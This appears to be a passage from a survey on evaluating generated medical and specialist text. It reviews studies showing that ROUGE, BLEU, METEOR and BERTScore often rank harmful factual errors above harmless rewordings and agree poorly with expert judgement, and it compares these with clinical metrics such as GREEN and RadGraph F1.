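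This problem is especially large in discharge summaries, which physicians write when a patient leaves hospital. The summary records what happened during the stay and what should happen next, and some of those decisions may not appear in any earlier note. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, compared physicians' summaries of 200 admissions with the notes that two language models received. A third model split each summary into single facts and checked whether the notes directly supported them:

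| Author of the summary | Facts | Supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 33,522 | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, a general model | 10,417 | 65.4% |
| Med42-v2-70B, a medical model | 11,900 | 63.5% |

A summariser that reproduced every supported fact and added nothing would therefore recover less than a fifth of the physicians' facts, giving it a fact-level F1 of 0.316.

The 18.8% may be too low, because the checking model did not count a fact as supported if it was only clinically plausible or inferred. More than a third of the facts in the machine summaries failed the same check, although the models had no information about the patient except the notes. Some of those facts may be reasonable inferences, and others may be invented. Dua and colleagues also stress that a physician's unsupported statement is not necessarily wrong, since it may come from a conversation with the patient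 or a decision made on the day of discharge.

The models also chose different supported facts than the physicians did. The physicians' summaries left out 3,574 of the general model's 6,814 supported facts and 4,829 of the medical model's 7,560. An overlap metric tends to give the candidate a lower score for including these facts, even though the patients' notes confirm them.

Dua and colleagues then measured how well the physician's and the model's summaries agreed on supported facts and, separately, on unsupported ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general model's agreement was 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported ones. Across admissions, both models' ROUGE-L scores correlated more strongly with agreement on unsupported facts than on supported ones. The same was true of BERTScore for the general model, but there was no clear difference for the medical one. A higher ROUGE-L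 on this task is therefore weak evidence that a system summarised its notes better.

### How two experts score against each other

If the reference is only one of several acceptable reports, a second expert's report on the same case should also score below 1. The size of that gap gives an idea of the limits of a machine's score as a measure of quality.

Experts' reports on the same case can differ in content as well as wording. In *AutoRG-Brain*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared junior radiologists' reports on 200 brain MRI cases with those of senior radiologists. Three juniors edited the hospital's standard template, while three others also saw an AI-generated draft and a map of the abnormal regions. The second group's reports were significantly closer to the seniors'. Lei and colleagues attribute this to fewer missed abnormalities and more detailed descriptions.

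Some of the improvement may also come from style, because the system had trained on reports from the same hospital. A system can learn a hospital's usual phrasing and still put a lesion in the wrong place, so it could score as high as a second expert without being as accurate. Agreement between experts is therefore a point of comparison, not an upper limit.

Sharma and colleagues used a version of BERTScore with a clinical encoder to compare what different readers said about the same chest X-ray. The average similarity was 0.350, yet the readers' agreement was 0.92 on pneumothorax, 0.90 on pleural effusion and 0.89 on cardiomegaly, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readers were thinking aloud, which probably produces more varied text than a formal report, and the 0.350 is not comparable with BERTScores from other encoders. Still, the result shows that experts can agree closely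 on major findings while describing them in very different words.

General summaries vary just as much. *References Matter* scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text, in three collections. The average ROUGE-L was between 0.249 and 0.285. In one collection, which had 11 human summaries of each news article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among an article's human summaries differed by about 35 points on a 100-point scale. The scores of the tested systems' outputs differed by less than 20 points, so the choice of human writer could affect a score more than the choice of system.

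### Would several references help?

When there are several references, a metric usually takes the candidate's highest score against any of them, or the average. A candidate with "enlarged cardiac silhouette" gets credit if at least one radiologist used that phrase. In Lin's 2004 tests on news, extra references improved ROUGE's correlation with human judgement, but only slightly for summaries of several articles.

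A few references cover only a small share of the ways to word a correct report. If a report involves ten independent choices between two equally good phrasings, there are 1,024 ways to write it, and four references cover at most four of them. Taking a candidate's highest score against any reference does not fully solve this, because a candidate that combines phrases from two references still differs from each. If the experts who wrote the references disagree about a finding, this method also rewards a candidate that agrees with the expert who is wrong.

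*References Matter* tested the effect of adding references on newer systems. For news summaries by 16 systems that predate large language models, more references consistently improved the correlation with human ratings of individual summaries. For a more varied collection summarised by four large language models, they had no effect or made the correlation slightly worse. When ROUGE used the score from the best-matching reference, it needed five to ten references before its ranking of systems was as stable as BERTScore's with one.

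Specialist datasets rarely contain even two references per case, because routine work produces one report and a second means paying another expert to repeat the job. Sharma and colleagues' collection has about two accounts per image, but these are spoken accounts rather than formal reports. The 103,592 accounts took an average of 6.9 minutes each, or roughly 12,000 hours of radiologists' time in total.

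As a cheaper substitute, Jeong and colleagues propose scoring each candidate against several of their machine-rewritten references and publishing how much the scores vary. This addresses differences in wording, structure and detail, but a model cannot, for example, add a measurement that the radiologist never recorded. The rewrites also repeat any errors in the original, such as a missed fracture.

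### When readers prefer the text that scores lower

A metric based on resemblance treats the human text as the best one available. In 2022, however, Goyal, Li and Durrett found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of older systems with higher ROUGE scores. In *References Matter*, which covered 12 genres of text, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries without knowing who had written them. Claude 3.5's summaries averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 4.54 and 4.22 for the human references. The students picked Claude's summary as the best for 17% of the documents, compared with 9% for the average human writer. The margins are small, but they leave little reason to lower a summary's score because it differs from the human one. Overlap metrics had little or no correlation with the students' ratings of individual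 machine summaries.

The evidence from specialist reports is less direct. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) finds that about 95% of papers proposing a method use ROUGE, and warns that overlap metrics can unfairly penalise paraphrases. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), legal experts rated machine-written headnotes, the short summaries that accompany Swiss court decisions. ROUGE and BERTScore correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings, at 0.14 to 0.26. Different wording cannot be the whole explanation, because a language model's grades correlated no better, at 0.26.

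## Harmful errors and harmless rewrites scored side by side

In the inspection example, the overlap metrics ranked a report with two wrong facts above a correct report that was worded differently. Several research teams have made known changes to real radiology reports to test whether the same thing happens there.

### Four hundred edited chest X-ray reports

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, had a language model rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one of twelve aspects each time, such as location, severity, size, negation or terminology. This produced 400 pairs of an original and a rewrite, half with a harmful error and half with a harmless change. Clinicians reviewed every pair.

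In one harmful pair, a 3 cm mass in the lingula, part of the left lung, becomes 8 cm, which could change how doctors stage and treat a cancer. In a harmless pair, a breathing tube's distance from the point where the windpipe divides changes from "within 1 cm" to within 0.9 cm.

A good metric would give the harmful versions low scores and the harmless versions high ones. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, for all the pairs and for some of the groups:

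| Change | ROUGE-L, harmful | ROUGE-L, harmless | METEOR, harmful | METEOR, harmless | BERTScore, harmful | BERTScore, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 87.9 | 66.0 | 89.4 | 70.2 | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| Size or distance | 95.8 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 82.0 | 99.1 | 93.8 |
| Negation | 88.7 | 46.6 | 90.6 | 49.2 | 97.7 | 88.9 |
| Location stated differently | 94.2 | 71.9 | 96.3 | 79.9 | 99.5 | 94.5 |
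| Location omitted | 89.1 | 86.7 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Style | 69.0 | 35.5 | 73.1 | 50.3 | 93.5 | 89.3 |

The harmful versions scored higher on average than the harmless ones on all three metrics. Li and colleagues sorted the pairs into 20 groups by aspect and type of error, each with ten harmful and ten harmless changes. Across the three metrics, the harmful versions had the higher average in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The exception was BERTScore on omitted locations, where the two averages were almost equal.

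GREEN, the error-counting metric, scored the harmless versions higher than the harmful ones on average, but the scores of 74.8 and 74.3 were too close to separate the two groups.

### How much the trimmed text explains

The harmful and harmless pairs also differ in how much of the surrounding report they include. Li and colleagues kept much of it in the harmful pairs, so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they often kept only the altered passage, so that metrics would not give a high score just because the rest of the text matched.

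Changing a word lowers an overlap metric's score less in a longer text, so this choice alone raises the scores of the harmful versions and lowers those of the harmless ones. Some of the harmless texts must have been very short, because BLEU averaged exactly 0 on the ten harmless restatements of severity, and the usual version of BLEU is 0 when two texts share no run of four words.

Two of the location examples show how large the effect can be. The harmful pair changes "multiple chronic appearing left-sided rib fractures" to "multiple chronic appearing right rib fractures". The harmless pair changes "new left retrocardiac opacity" to "new opacity behind the heart on the left side". Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores, first as bare phrases and then with the same 50 words of matching text added to each, are:

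| Pair | Phrase alone | With 50 matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: wrong side | 0.769 | 0.973 |
| Harmless: same meaning | 0.462 | 0.938 |

The harmful version scores only 0.04 higher than the harmless one when both pairs keep the extra text, but 0.51 higher when only the harmful pair keeps it. The 22-point gap in average ROUGE-L is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the metric favours harmful errors in reports of normal length.

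The direction of the gap is more stable. The harmful version in this example scores higher with or without the extra text, because rewording a finding usually changes more words than reversing it does.

Among the harmful pairs alone, ROUGE-L also falls as the amount of editing increases. Trimming cannot explain the differences among these pairs because they all kept their context. Wrong sizes, which often change a single number, had the highest average ROUGE-L of the 20 groups, and harmful changes of style had the lowest. In one of these style changes, "bilateral left greater than right pleural effusion" became "fluid accumulation on both sides of the chest, more on the right". The rewrite puts the larger effusion on the wrong side, but most of its lost overlap comes from the new wording around that error.

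Trimming also makes no difference to the two size examples, because each replaces one number with another. If the software keeps "0.9" as one token, ROUGE and METEOR count one mismatch in each case and cannot score the 8 cm mass as the worse error.

In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 400 pairs to test whether each metric could separate harmful errors from harmless rewrites. They labelled pairs scoring below a cut-off as harmful, and looked for the cut-off that made this about equally accurate for both halves. With the best such cut-off for BERTScore, only 24% of the labels in each half were right, compared with 50% for guessing. Labelling the high-scoring pairs as harmful instead would have been right for 76%, though much of that accuracy probably comes from the trimming.

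The texts contain enough information to tell most of the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. Lu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to list the errors and judge how serious each was, and it classified 91.5% of the harmful pairs and 84% of the harmless ones correctly.

### Same and opposite meanings

A fairer design makes both versions from the same text and trims neither. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, had a language model rewrite 847 short radiology texts twice, once with the same meaning and once with the opposite meaning. Each metric compared both rewrites with the original and passed if it scored the same-meaning one higher.

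An overlap metric can score a harmful error above a harmless rewrite, as an invented example shows. If the original is "there is no pleural effusion", the opposite statement "there is a pleural effusion" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.8. "The pleural space is free of fluid" means the same as the original but scores 0.333.

ROUGE-L ranked the two rewrites correctly in 11.7% of cases, BERTScore in 14.0% and METEOR in 16.8%. All three were much worse than guessing.

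*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test and found a less extreme result. The study removed 248 of the 847 sets because the rewrite had failed or the text did not describe an imaging finding. On the remaining 599, ROUGE-L was right in 47% of cases, METEOR in 52% and GREEN in 98%. The study did not include BERTScore.

The two sets of figures cannot both come from the same texts and software. Zhao and colleagues' 11.7% means that ROUGE-L ranked about 99 of the 847 sets correctly, but Yang and colleagues counted 283 correct rankings in the smaller collection. Removing bad examples cannot increase the number of correct rankings. In both studies, ROUGE-L and METEOR did no better than chance, or only trivially better, at telling a finding from its opposite.

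### Scores as the errors get worse

A metric could fail such comparisons and still be useful if its score fell steadily as a report got worse. Li and colleagues checked this with four reports, each edited at five levels of severity. The average scores moved in the same directions for all the metrics they tested:

| Level | Change to the report | Score compared with the level before |
|---|---|---|
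| 0 | Different wording or order | |
| 1 | Minor inaccuracies that do not affect care | Lower |
| 2 | One harmful error | Higher |
| 3 | Several harmful errors | Lower |
| 4 | A contradiction within the report | Higher |

At level 2, for example, "right lower and left upper lobes" became "left lower and right middle lobes". At level 4, a report stated that a catheter had been removed and later described the same catheter as badly positioned.

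The rise from level 1 to level 2 has the same weakness as the main experiment, because the harmful edits left more of the text unchanged than the harmless ones did. The rise from level 3 to level 4 is harder to dismiss, since both levels contain harmful errors. Li and colleagues attribute it to the size of the edits, because a single added sentence can create a contradiction, while several separate errors alter more of the report. The test used only four reports, though, so it illustrates the effect but gives little basis for measuring it.

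Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind on 2,448 hospital reports of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, translated into English. They made five versions of each report:

1. The same findings in different words.
2. One abnormal finding changed to normal.
3. Two abnormal findings changed to normal.
4. Every abnormal finding changed to normal.
5. Every statement reversed, so that normal findings became abnormal and abnormal ones normal.

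All five versions also had random synonym substitutions, so that the correct version would not stand out by its wording. A metric should score each version above the next:

| Metric | Neighbouring versions in the right order | All five in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| ROUGE-2 | 60.7% | 6.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 52.2% | 2.5% |
| METEOR | 59.9% | 5.8% |
| RadSEM | 95.0% | 81.9% |
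| *Guessing* | *50%* | *0.8%* |

The overlap metrics did better when the versions were further apart. Over all pairs of versions, ROUGE-L was right 65.1% of the time and METEOR 70.9%. But omitting a single abnormality from an otherwise correct report often changed the score less than the choice of synonyms did.

The clearest failure came at the last step, where ROUGE-L scored the fully reversed report higher than the all-normal one in 56% of cases and METEOR did so in 60%. The all-normal report no longer names the patient's abnormalities. Full reversal reintroduces terms for abnormalities, some of which match the reference even though the statements around them are false.

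RadSEM's high figures need some caution because Yang and colleagues created the metric themselves, and it splits reports into single findings by the same rules they used to build the test. This advantage does not affect how ROUGE and METEOR compare with guessing. GREEN ordered only 55.7% of neighbouring versions correctly, although ties counted as failures.

### Rephrased and corrupted CT reports

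*CTest-Metric* measures the effects of rewording and of errors separately. It uses chest CT reports, which have more anatomical detail and a wider vocabulary than chest X-ray reports.

For the rewording test, seven models wrote reports from CT scans, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rephrased them with instructions to keep the clinical content. The overlap scores against the radiologists' reports fell by 1% to 49% of their original value, depending on the metric and the model that wrote the report. GREEN and CRG, a metric based on disease labels, were the most stable.

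The second test used the same prompting method to put errors, mostly wrong sides and reversed negations, into the radiologists' own reports. Compared with the score for an unaltered report, GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with multiple errors. With multiple errors, BERTScore fell by only about 0.02, the smallest drop of the eight metrics.

BERTScore's narrow range exaggerates the difference between its drop and GREEN's. If the software used its default English model, rescaling would turn BERTScore's drop of 0.02 into 0.12, which is still only a fifth of GREEN's drop. But for a single error, GREEN's drop is also small, at 0.08.

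For the third test, the researchers selected 25 reports from each of the seven models, choosing those on which the metrics disagreed most, and clinical experts rated all 175. The overlap metrics had Spearman correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 with the experts' ratings. RadGraph F1, which compares clinical terms and their relations, reached 0.53, and GREEN reached 0.70. CRG's correlation was negative even though rewording had barely affected its scores, so a metric can be unaffected by style and still measure quality poorly.

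Selecting cases where the metrics disagree is a good way to find out which one to trust when they conflict. But the correlations do not apply to ordinary reports, where the metrics may agree more with each other and with the experts. The ratings came from only two reviewers, who sought a second opinion when a case was unclear.

A more serious limit is that nobody independently checked the language model's edits. If a rephrasing accidentally changed a finding, the overlap metrics would look more sensitive to style than they are, and if a planted error changed nothing important, every metric would look less sensitive to errors than it is.

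Another study, by Lu and colleagues, gives some idea of how often such edits fail. They made 4,000 new pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, and had a clinician check 400 of them. The clinician flagged 28 (7%), some because the edit had made no meaningful difference and others because the severity label was wrong. An error rate of that size would not account for the difference between BERTScore and GREEN, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B is unknown.

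### Errors that radiologists found for themselves

Corbière and colleagues asked radiologists to find the errors rather than relying on the planned edits. They took 100 reports on CT scans of the chest or abdomen and had a language model write three candidates for each, with between zero and seven planted errors. The three candidates for a scan had the same style and a similar length, so they differed mainly in content.

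Two radiologists read each of the 300 candidates beside the reference without knowing which errors the model had planted. They recorded every error they found and marked those that would change the patient's management or follow-up. Kendall's coefficient between each metric and the radiologists' counts was:

| Compared with the radiologists | All errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.06 |
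| BERTScore | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The other radiologist | 0.69 | 0.40 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore were almost unrelated to the number of errors. Part of the reason may be that the correlations cover all 300 candidates together, while the three candidates for each scan shared a writing style that varied between scans. A terse style lowers the overlap with the reference for all three, however many errors each contains. The result is therefore a poor measure of how well ROUGE-L would rank three reports in the same style. It is more relevant in practice because these metrics are usually used to score reports from systems that write differently.

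GREEN's 0.16 is far below the 0.70 it reached in *CTest-Metric*. Kendall's coefficient tends to be smaller than Spearman's for the same data, and one study used edited versions of radiologists' reports while the other used the output of real systems. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat either number as a general estimate of GREEN's accuracy on CT reports.

The radiologists' judgements also raise doubts about the labels in planted-error tests. Corbière and colleagues intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they recorded to be so. Most of the recorded errors were invented findings, and the radiologists considered 71% of these insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. They rarely reported errors where none had been planted, recording only three in 32 readings of such candidates.

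A test that relies on the planner's harm labels may therefore count many harmless changes as harmful. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by having clinicians validate their labels, but reviewing an edit made to be harmful is a weaker check than finding the error blind.

### Planted errors outside radiology

Similar experiments on other kinds of text are further from the situation of someone reading a domain report. Huang and colleagues used altered sentences from specialist financial text, but tested only one sentence at a time. The most direct test on longer texts uses summaries of stories. In *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025), GPT-4o introduced factual errors into every sentence of the reference summaries by replacing a few specific words. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell very little, while a fact-checking metric fell significantly.

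The design makes a small drop in ROUGE-L almost certain, because the edits left most of the words in place. The researchers chose small edits because entirely new sentences would have penalised ROUGE and BERTScore unfairly. The result still helps show the extent of the problem, since a summary with something false in every sentence is much worse than a radiology report with one left-right error, yet its scores stayed close to those of the original. Story summaries also have few of the template sentences that fill out a radiology report, so routine phrases cannot be the only reason that errors lower the scores so little.

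*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a broader test from 2021, *GO FIGURE*, in which Gabriel and colleagues checked whether ten metrics respond to the degree of factual error in a summary. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L often failed, and sometimes gave higher scores to the more corrupted summaries.

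## How the scores compare with expert judgement in different fields

Tests with planted errors are controlled, but real systems make several kinds of mistake at once, and their reports also differ from the reference in wording and length. Researchers have therefore asked specialists to judge real output and measured how well overlap scores correlate with those judgements. The correlations range from above 0.8 for short weather forecasts to clearly negative for disaster reports.

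### Wind forecasts for oil rigs

In an early test of this kind, *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, Belz and Reiter (2006) compared five systems that write short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, such as "SSW 16-20 backing SSE variable 4-8 later". All five received the same list of wind directions, speeds and times, so they chose the wording but not the content. One system, SumTime, followed hand-written rules. The other four shared a grammar trained on human forecasts but picked among the possible wordings in different ways.

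Nine people with experience of reading offshore forecasts rated the texts for readability, clarity and appropriateness, with the wind data in front of them. Two meteorologists supplied the references by rewriting the original human forecasts. These are the averages over 18 forecasts, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the forecast | Experts | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
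| SumTime (handwritten rules) | 0.762 | 0.552 | 0.192 |
| Most common wording | 0.716 | 0.613 | 0.315 |
| Original human forecasts | 0.644 | 0.877 | 0.569 |
| Random choice, weighted by frequency | 0.622 | 0.478 | 0.156 |
| Word-pair statistics | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.223 |
| Unweighted random choice | 0.484 | 0.296 | 0.075 |

Across the five systems, BLEU-4 had a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the experts' judgements, and ROUGE-4 had 0.61. NIST, a version of BLEU that gives rarer phrases more weight, reached 0.82 and predicted the experts' average judgement slightly better than a typical single expert did.

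These figures depend heavily on the unweighted random system, which came last in the experts' ranking and on both metrics in the table. Without it, ROUGE-4's correlation over the remaining four systems would be only 0.22 and BLEU-4's would be 0.60.

The metrics also disagreed with the experts about the best system. The experts preferred SumTime, but every metric in the study gave the top score to the system that always used the most common wording. SumTime wrote "by midnight" where human forecasters more often wrote "by late evening" or "later". Its developers had sometimes avoided the most common phrase on purpose, as with "later", which readers disliked because it has another meaning in a different type of forecast. A metric that rewards resemblance to human forecasts penalises such choices even though they help the reader.

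The experts rated two of the systems above the original human forecasts, but the human forecasts scored far higher on the metrics. They scored higher partly because the meteorologists had made the references by rewriting those same forecasts.

Reiter and Belz (2009) concluded from two studies of wind forecasts, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, that the metrics may usefully measure language quality but not content. They note that comparing a generated text with a human one measures how closely the system matches what writers do, while most human evaluations measure a text's effect on readers.

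Ratings are also an imperfect standard. Reiter and Belz cite a study of neonatal intensive care in which people preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to make the correct decision from the summaries.

### Six radiologists and fifty chest X-rays

Developers of many recent radiology metrics test them on ReXVal, a set of expert ratings that Yu and colleagues released in 2023. Six radiologists compared each of 50 original chest X-ray reports with four candidate reports. They counted the candidates' errors in six categories, such as false findings, omissions and wrong locations, and marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

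Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* that each of the four candidates scored highly on a different metric: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 or a comparison of disease labels. The candidates were therefore not a random sample of any system's output, and ReXVal contains few of the poor reports that score low on every metric.

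*Faithful AI in Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that Yu and colleagues found BERTScore and RadGraph F1 more reliable than BLEU and the disease labels when compared with radiologists' judgement. They also built RadCliQ, a weighted combination of existing metrics, which agreed with the radiologists better than any of its components. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a later review, also describes RadCliQ as the closest to human judgement and RadGraph F1 as the best single metric.

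The radiologists did not agree closely. Li and colleagues correlated the error counts of every pair of radiologists. For significant errors, the average correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the category and on which metric had selected the candidates. For insignificant errors, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.32. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with these counts is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

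Disagreement also limits how high a metric's correlation can go. Suppose that any two radiologists' counts correlate at $r$ and that they differ only through independent random error. A metric that matched the true number of errors exactly would then have this correlation with the average count of $k$ radiologists:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Agreement between radiologists ($r$) on clinically significant omissions was between 0.41 and 0.45. When $r$ is 0.45, the highest correlation a metric can be expected to reach is 0.67 with one radiologist's ratings and 0.91 with the average of six radiologists' ratings. When $r$ is 0.12, the lowest agreement for any category of significant error, these limits fall to 0.35 and 0.67.

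Averaging six counts therefore removes much of the problem if the disagreement is random. It helps less if the radiologists apply different standards, for instance if only some count a vague phrase as an error. Li and colleagues' figures also apply to single categories, and radiologists may agree more on the total. But even the lowest of these limits is well above zero, so rater disagreement alone cannot explain a near-zero correlation with the number of significant errors.

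A good result on ReXVal may not carry over to other reports. Calamida and colleagues had two radiologists agree on the errors in 100 reports that one system wrote for the Indiana X-rays. RadCliQ's correlation with the total number of errors was 0.33, compared with 0.68 and 0.73 on two of the four groups of ReXVal candidates. Part of the drop is probably because RadCliQ's developers fitted its weights to radiologists' error counts. BLEU's correlation was only 0.18 for all errors and 0.14 for significant ones. They did not compare ROUGE or BERTScore with the two radiologists' judgements.

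### Newer chest X-ray systems

Xu and colleagues extended ReXVal's method to reports from three systems, each of which wrote one candidate for each of 208 imaging studies. The radiologists marked the same categories of error and added one for bad grammar and readability. As the earlier discussion of encoders mentioned, BERTScore did much better when the comparison stayed within a single imaging study. The table gives Kendall's coefficients with the number of significant errors, where a good metric should be negative. For comparisons within a study, Xu and colleagues list only the three best metrics, so some cells are empty:

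| Reports compared | GREEN | BERTScore | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 624 candidates together | −0.183 | −0.027 | −0.038 | 0.034 |
| Three candidates for the same study | −0.195 | −0.160 | | −0.153 |
| The same, Findings only | −0.196 | −0.132 | | −0.168 |
| The same, Impressions only | | −0.225 | −0.215 | |

When candidates for all the X-rays were compared together, none of the three overlap metrics had a correlation with expert judgement that differed reliably from zero. X-rays differ in ways that have little to do with a system's quality. An X-ray with many abnormalities gives a system more chances to make errors, and unusual wording in the radiologist's report lowers the overlap for all three candidates. Comparing candidates for the same X-ray removes both effects.

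Within a study, BERTScore came close to GREEN, and their margins of error overlap widely. Neither is accurate, however, since if there are no ties, BERTScore's coefficient of −0.160 means it ranks about 58% of pairs correctly, and GREEN's −0.195 means about 60%. BLEU's result is less certain because it is based on only 89 of the 208 studies.

Grammar and readability was the only category in which BERTScore ranked among the top three metrics and had a coefficient reliably different from zero (−0.251). It was also the best metric for wrong locations, but its coefficient there was only −0.068, which could easily be chance. No metric had a reliable link with the number of false findings. These results fit Reiter and Belz's conclusion from the wind forecasts that the metrics judged language better than content.

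In *Automatic Radiology Report Generation* (Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists, both co-authors of the paper, counted errors in 47 generated reports. BERTScore, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L tended to be lower for reports with more errors, but the link was weak, and scores varied widely among reports with few errors. Each radiologist found no errors in 29 of the reports, which left only 18 for testing whether the scores fall as errors increase.

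In *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, GPT-4 wrote Impressions from the image, the written findings or both. The metrics correlated moderately with the radiological score for Impressions based on the image, but the results varied with the type of input. The study also found a possible bias in the ratings, as Impressions that readers took to be human-written averaged 18.1 points, compared with 13.4 for those they took to be AI-generated. Readers may have marked down text they thought was AI-generated, or better text may have looked more human.

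### Consultation notes and the time needed to correct them

Overlap metrics had one of their best results in Moramarco and colleagues' study of consultation notes. For each of 57 mock consultations, five clinicians corrected the same five notes, one of which the consulting doctor had written, and listed the errors. The researchers then compared the scores from 18 metrics with the number of errors and the time the clinicians spent on corrections.

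Levenshtein distance, one of the simplest metrics, did best overall. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, without using the meaning of the words. For example, changing "3 cm" to either "9 cm" or "3 mm" takes one substitution.

The study used three different texts as references. One was the original doctor's note, another was the candidate after a clinician had corrected it, and the last was the rough notes that each clinician took while listening. The table gives Spearman correlations with correction time, with signs adjusted so that higher is always better:

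| Metric | Doctor's note as reference | Corrected candidate as reference | Clinician's rough notes as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.780 | 0.453 |
| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.688 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.384 | 0.646 | 0.285 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.334 | 0.627 | 0.160 |
| Matching medical concepts | 0.334 | 0.508 | 0.118 |

The correlations in the middle column are the highest but the least useful. The more words a clinician changes in a candidate, the more the corrected version differs from the original and the longer the correction takes, so the correlation mostly shows that more editing takes more time. A developer would also have to pay a clinician to write the corrected version before calculating these scores.

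The doctor's note is a more realistic reference. With it, METEOR barely beat the baseline of note length, which had a correlation of 0.413, and ROUGE did worse. Only Levenshtein distance and BERTScore were clearly better. These correlations may be too high, because the doctor's note was also one of the five candidates. If the calculation included it, its perfect score against itself would have raised the correlations, since doctors' notes tended to need less correction.

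The correlations with the number of errors look stronger. For incorrect statements and omissions together, they were 0.661 for ROUGE-L F1, 0.674 for METEOR and 0.710 for BERTScore. But these figures use each metric's average score over all three references, including the corrected candidate, so the editing again raises them. Moramarco and colleagues did not report the correlation for the doctor's note alone.

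ROUGE-L's precision and recall tracked different kinds of error, as their formulas suggest they should:

| ROUGE-L measure | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.607 | 0.306 |
| Recall | 0.374 | 0.660 |

Reporting precision and recall would tell a developer more than reporting F1 alone. Neither measures how serious an error is. Moramarco and colleagues also counted all errors equally, whether or not the clinicians had marked them as critical.

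Correction time is useful to a clinic that wants to save staff time, and its use in the study partly explains why edit distance did so well. But it is a poor measure of harm, since a clinician can correct a dangerous dose in a second and spend a minute reorganising a harmless paragraph. The study also used older models and covered only the part of the note that records the patient's account.

### Conclusions of medical evidence reviews

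A systematic review gathers the research on a medical question, and doctors use its conclusion to learn what a treatment does, for whom, and how strong the evidence is. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) studied six systems that write such conclusions from the abstracts of the underlying papers. The references were the reviews' own conclusions, written by researchers for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews.

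Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared 597 machine summaries with the references. They rated each summary's fluency and checked whether it described the same patients, treatment and outcome as its reference, reported the same direction of effect, and claimed the same strength of evidence. On individual summaries, ROUGE and BERTScore had almost no correlation with any of these four measures (−0.035 to 0.036).

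Flaws in the reference cannot explain this result, because the annotators judged agreement with the same human-written text that ROUGE and BERTScore used.

Wang and colleagues also asked five raters, one of whom had biomedical training, which of two summaries better reflected the reference. They combined 452 such comparisons into an overall ranking. The systems ranked as follows, with 1 as the best:

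| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Same patients, treatment and outcome | Same direction of effect | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

BERTScore ranked SciSpace first, but the raters ranked it last. Spearman's correlation with the raters' preference, calculated from these ranks, is 0.03 for ROUGE and −0.20 for BERTScore. The correlation with agreement on patients, treatment and outcome is −0.66 for ROUGE and −0.77 for BERTScore. Averaging over many summaries did not make the metrics reliable here, although it is supposed to.

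Stock phrases may be part of the reason. Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, far more often than in the human-written ones. One common phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", which is a conclusion about the treatment. A system that uses this phrase for every review gains word overlap whenever the reference contains it, regardless of what the studies found.

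With only six systems, moving one or two of them in the ranking would change these correlations a lot. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original, so the human ranking was not fully stable either. The annotators agreed well on the direction of the effect but poorly on whether the outcomes matched.

The metrics' rankings also changed with the sample. SciSpace had the lowest BERTScore on the contest's full test set but the highest on the smaller set of summaries that people judged, where the averages were also calculated differently.

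*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) also found limited agreement between automatic metrics and human judgements. GPT-4's judgements agreed more closely with the human ones, with correlations of 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factual accuracy, but only when it could compare the summaries with the abstracts of the original papers. Several metrics designed to check factual accuracy, including one based on a language model, correlated weakly with the human judgements.

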